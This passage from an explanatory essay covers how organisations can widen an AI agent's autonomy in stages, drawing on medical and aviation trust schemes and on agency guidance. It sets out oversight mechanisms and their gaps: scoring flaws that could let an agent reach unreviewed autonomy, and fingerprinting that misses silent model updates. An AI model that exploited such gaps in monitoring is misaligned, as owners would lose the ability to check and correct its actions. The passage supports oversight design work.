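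Schachter's system instead multiplies the stakes by the chance of failure and by the uncertainty about that chance, and lets the action go ahead without review if the product is low. Suppose the stakes are at their maximum of 1, the agent fails 15 percent of the time, and a long record has reduced the uncertainty to 0.01. The product is 0.0015, half the product for an email that the system would delay so the user could cancel it. The owner is nearly certain that the agent fails often, but this certainty lowers the product and makes review less likely. Uncertainty is a good reason to collect more evidence, but a known failure rate of 15 percent is enough reason to review high-stakes work.

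### How people earn permission to do risky work

Hospitals have long divided trust by task. They give surgeons privileges for particular procedures, and a surgeon who wants to perform a new one has to apply for that privilege. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a period of focused evaluation for new privileges, even if the surgeon has a long and spotless record elsewhere. A colleague might watch the first few operations or review the patients' notes afterwards.

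There is good evidence that surgeons' results depend on the procedure. A 2016 study by Nikhil Sahni and colleagues covered about 25,000 American surgeons and eight kinds of operation. For six of the eight, patients were less likely to die if their surgeon specialised in that operation, even after the researchers allowed for how many of those operations the surgeon performed.

Skilled surgeons make more mistakes when a procedure is new to them. Keyhole gallbladder removal spread around 1990 among surgeons who already knew the open operation. The Southern Surgeons Club followed 55 surgeons through more than 8,800 of the new operations and estimated the chance of injuring the bile duct at 1.7 percent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 percent in the fiftieth.

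A language model gains most of its skill in training, so an agent that gets 5 percent of its first refunds wrong may still get 5 percent wrong a year later. Close supervision at the start mainly helps the owner learn how good the agent is.

Medical training grants trust task by task and in steps. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed entrustable professional activities, which are units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. On the usual scale, a trainee first only watches, then acts with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor close by, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee can be ready to admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room when inserting a tube into a vein.

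It is less clear that supervisors' ratings predict how well doctors will do later. In 2024, Bradley Gray and colleagues studied nearly 7,000 recently trained hospital doctors in the United States whose supervisors had rated them on "milestones", a related scheme for judging competence. The ratings had no clear relation to whether the doctors' patients died or returned to hospital. Scores on a certification exam were related to these outcomes, and the death rate within seven days was about 8 percent lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors may rate nearly everyone as ready, so the ratings vary too little to predict much. An engineer's general impressions of agents could have the same problem, so it is worth giving every agent the same test as well.

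Pilots need a separate type rating for each kind of airliner. After getting one, an American airline pilot first flies passengers under the supervision of an experienced check pilot. Airlines normally can't pair two pilots who each have fewer than 75 hours on the type. It is hard to measure how well type ratings predict safe flying, because accidents are rare and nobody lets unrated pilots fly airliners for comparison.

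The type rating that covered the Boeing 737 MAX was too broad a category. Regulators gave the MAX the same rating as the previous 737, so pilots could switch after a short computer course. At first, the course didn't mention a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. That system played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators later required training in a simulator. Pilots had learned much of what they needed to fly the MAX from thousands of hours on the older 737, but they couldn't have learned about the new system that way because the older aircraft didn't have it.

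### A first unfamiliar task

At first, the agent can decide real refund requests as they arrive without its decisions taking effect. A person decides the same requests without seeing the agent's answers, because someone who saw them might just agree. After 100 or 200 requests, the owner has a first success rate to put into the pooling formula. This trial will miss anything that depends on customers' reactions, such as whether they send more dishonest claims once they learn which stories work.

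The agent can then make real decisions that someone can still undo. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, but the company can hold each refund for a day before the money leaves. Schachter's agents announce some actions and wait 10 to 20 minutes so that the user can cancel. The timer pauses when the user is unavailable. Schachter found that moving from approving everything to glancing at these notices saved more effort than the later step to full autonomy. A delay only protects the company if somebody looks at the pending actions, so the owner should check whether people ever cancel any.

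Reviewing a random sample is the next step. Suppose the agent decides 100 refunds a day and a person checks ten of them. If the agent gets 5 percent wrong and the reviewer misses nothing, the first error should turn up after about 20 checks, or two days. By then, about nine wrong refunds will have gone through unchecked, costing $270 at $30 each. The reviewer would need 30 days without finding an error to show that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

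Reviewers also have to record how much they corrected. Schachter's agents at first reached full autonomy on work that people were rewriting before they approved it. The system now gives less credit the more the user changes. A draft counts as 0.3 of a success if the user changes between 16 and 40 percent of it. But the system doesn't count the other 0.7 as failure, so an agent whose drafts all needed that much rewriting would still meet Schachter's thresholds for full autonomy after 38 drafts. Counting it would keep the agent's score at around 30 percent.

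The owner can raise the limit on unreviewed refunds in steps, say from $50 to $200 and then to $1,000. If a review costs $20 and catches every error, skipping it saves money on $200 refunds only if fewer than 10 percent of them are wrong, and on $1,000 refunds only if fewer than 2 percent are. A daily cap on total refunds is also useful, because one misunderstanding can affect hundreds of requests before anyone notices. The owner should decide in advance which results would lower the limit again, because that is harder to decide fairly after months of good work.

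GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, widened access to its coding agents in a similar way. According to IMDA, only GovTech's own employees could use them at first, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The second phase adds developers in other government agencies, then contractors, and gradually allows approved connections.

After a change to the agent, the owner should repeat the stages that the change affects. IMDA suggests a light review for small edits to instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that can detect such changes automatically. It calculates a digital fingerprint from the agent's model, tools, instructions and settings when someone approves the agent, and raises an alarm if the fingerprint no longer matches. This would catch an employee quietly giving the agent a new tool, but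 it might miss a provider updating a model without changing its name. Schachter's system allows for such updates by giving old results less weight in any category the agent hasn't worked in for a week. When one agent's emails got worse after a model update, the system reduced that agent's autonomy within two weeks.

### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, supports most of these steps, but it says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which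 actions those are.

The six agencies also recommend trust scores for agents, in one line of a long list. They advise lowering trust in an agent when it behaves unusually, but don't explain how to calculate a score or whether to divide it by domain. They also say that decisions to expand an agent's work should rest on continuous evaluation. This advice fits the evidence that a sudden failure justifies withdrawing a permission more than a long clean run justifies granting a new one.

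IMDA is more permissive. It accepts that people can't oversee every step once agents are widely used, and gives payments above a set amount as an example of actions that need approval. Under that approach, the software company could let its agent pay $50 refunds without review. The six agencies probably wouldn't consider this low-risk, because the agent would have access to customers' accounts and the payment system.

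In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own interim guidance. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls, and not to rely on safety features built into the model. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, lists isolated test environments, human oversight and tight access controls among the recommendations. It makes sense to decide first how much autonomy the work needs, because a good record can tempt an owner to grant permissions the work doesn't require. If the company gets three refund requests a week, a person can review them all for $60.
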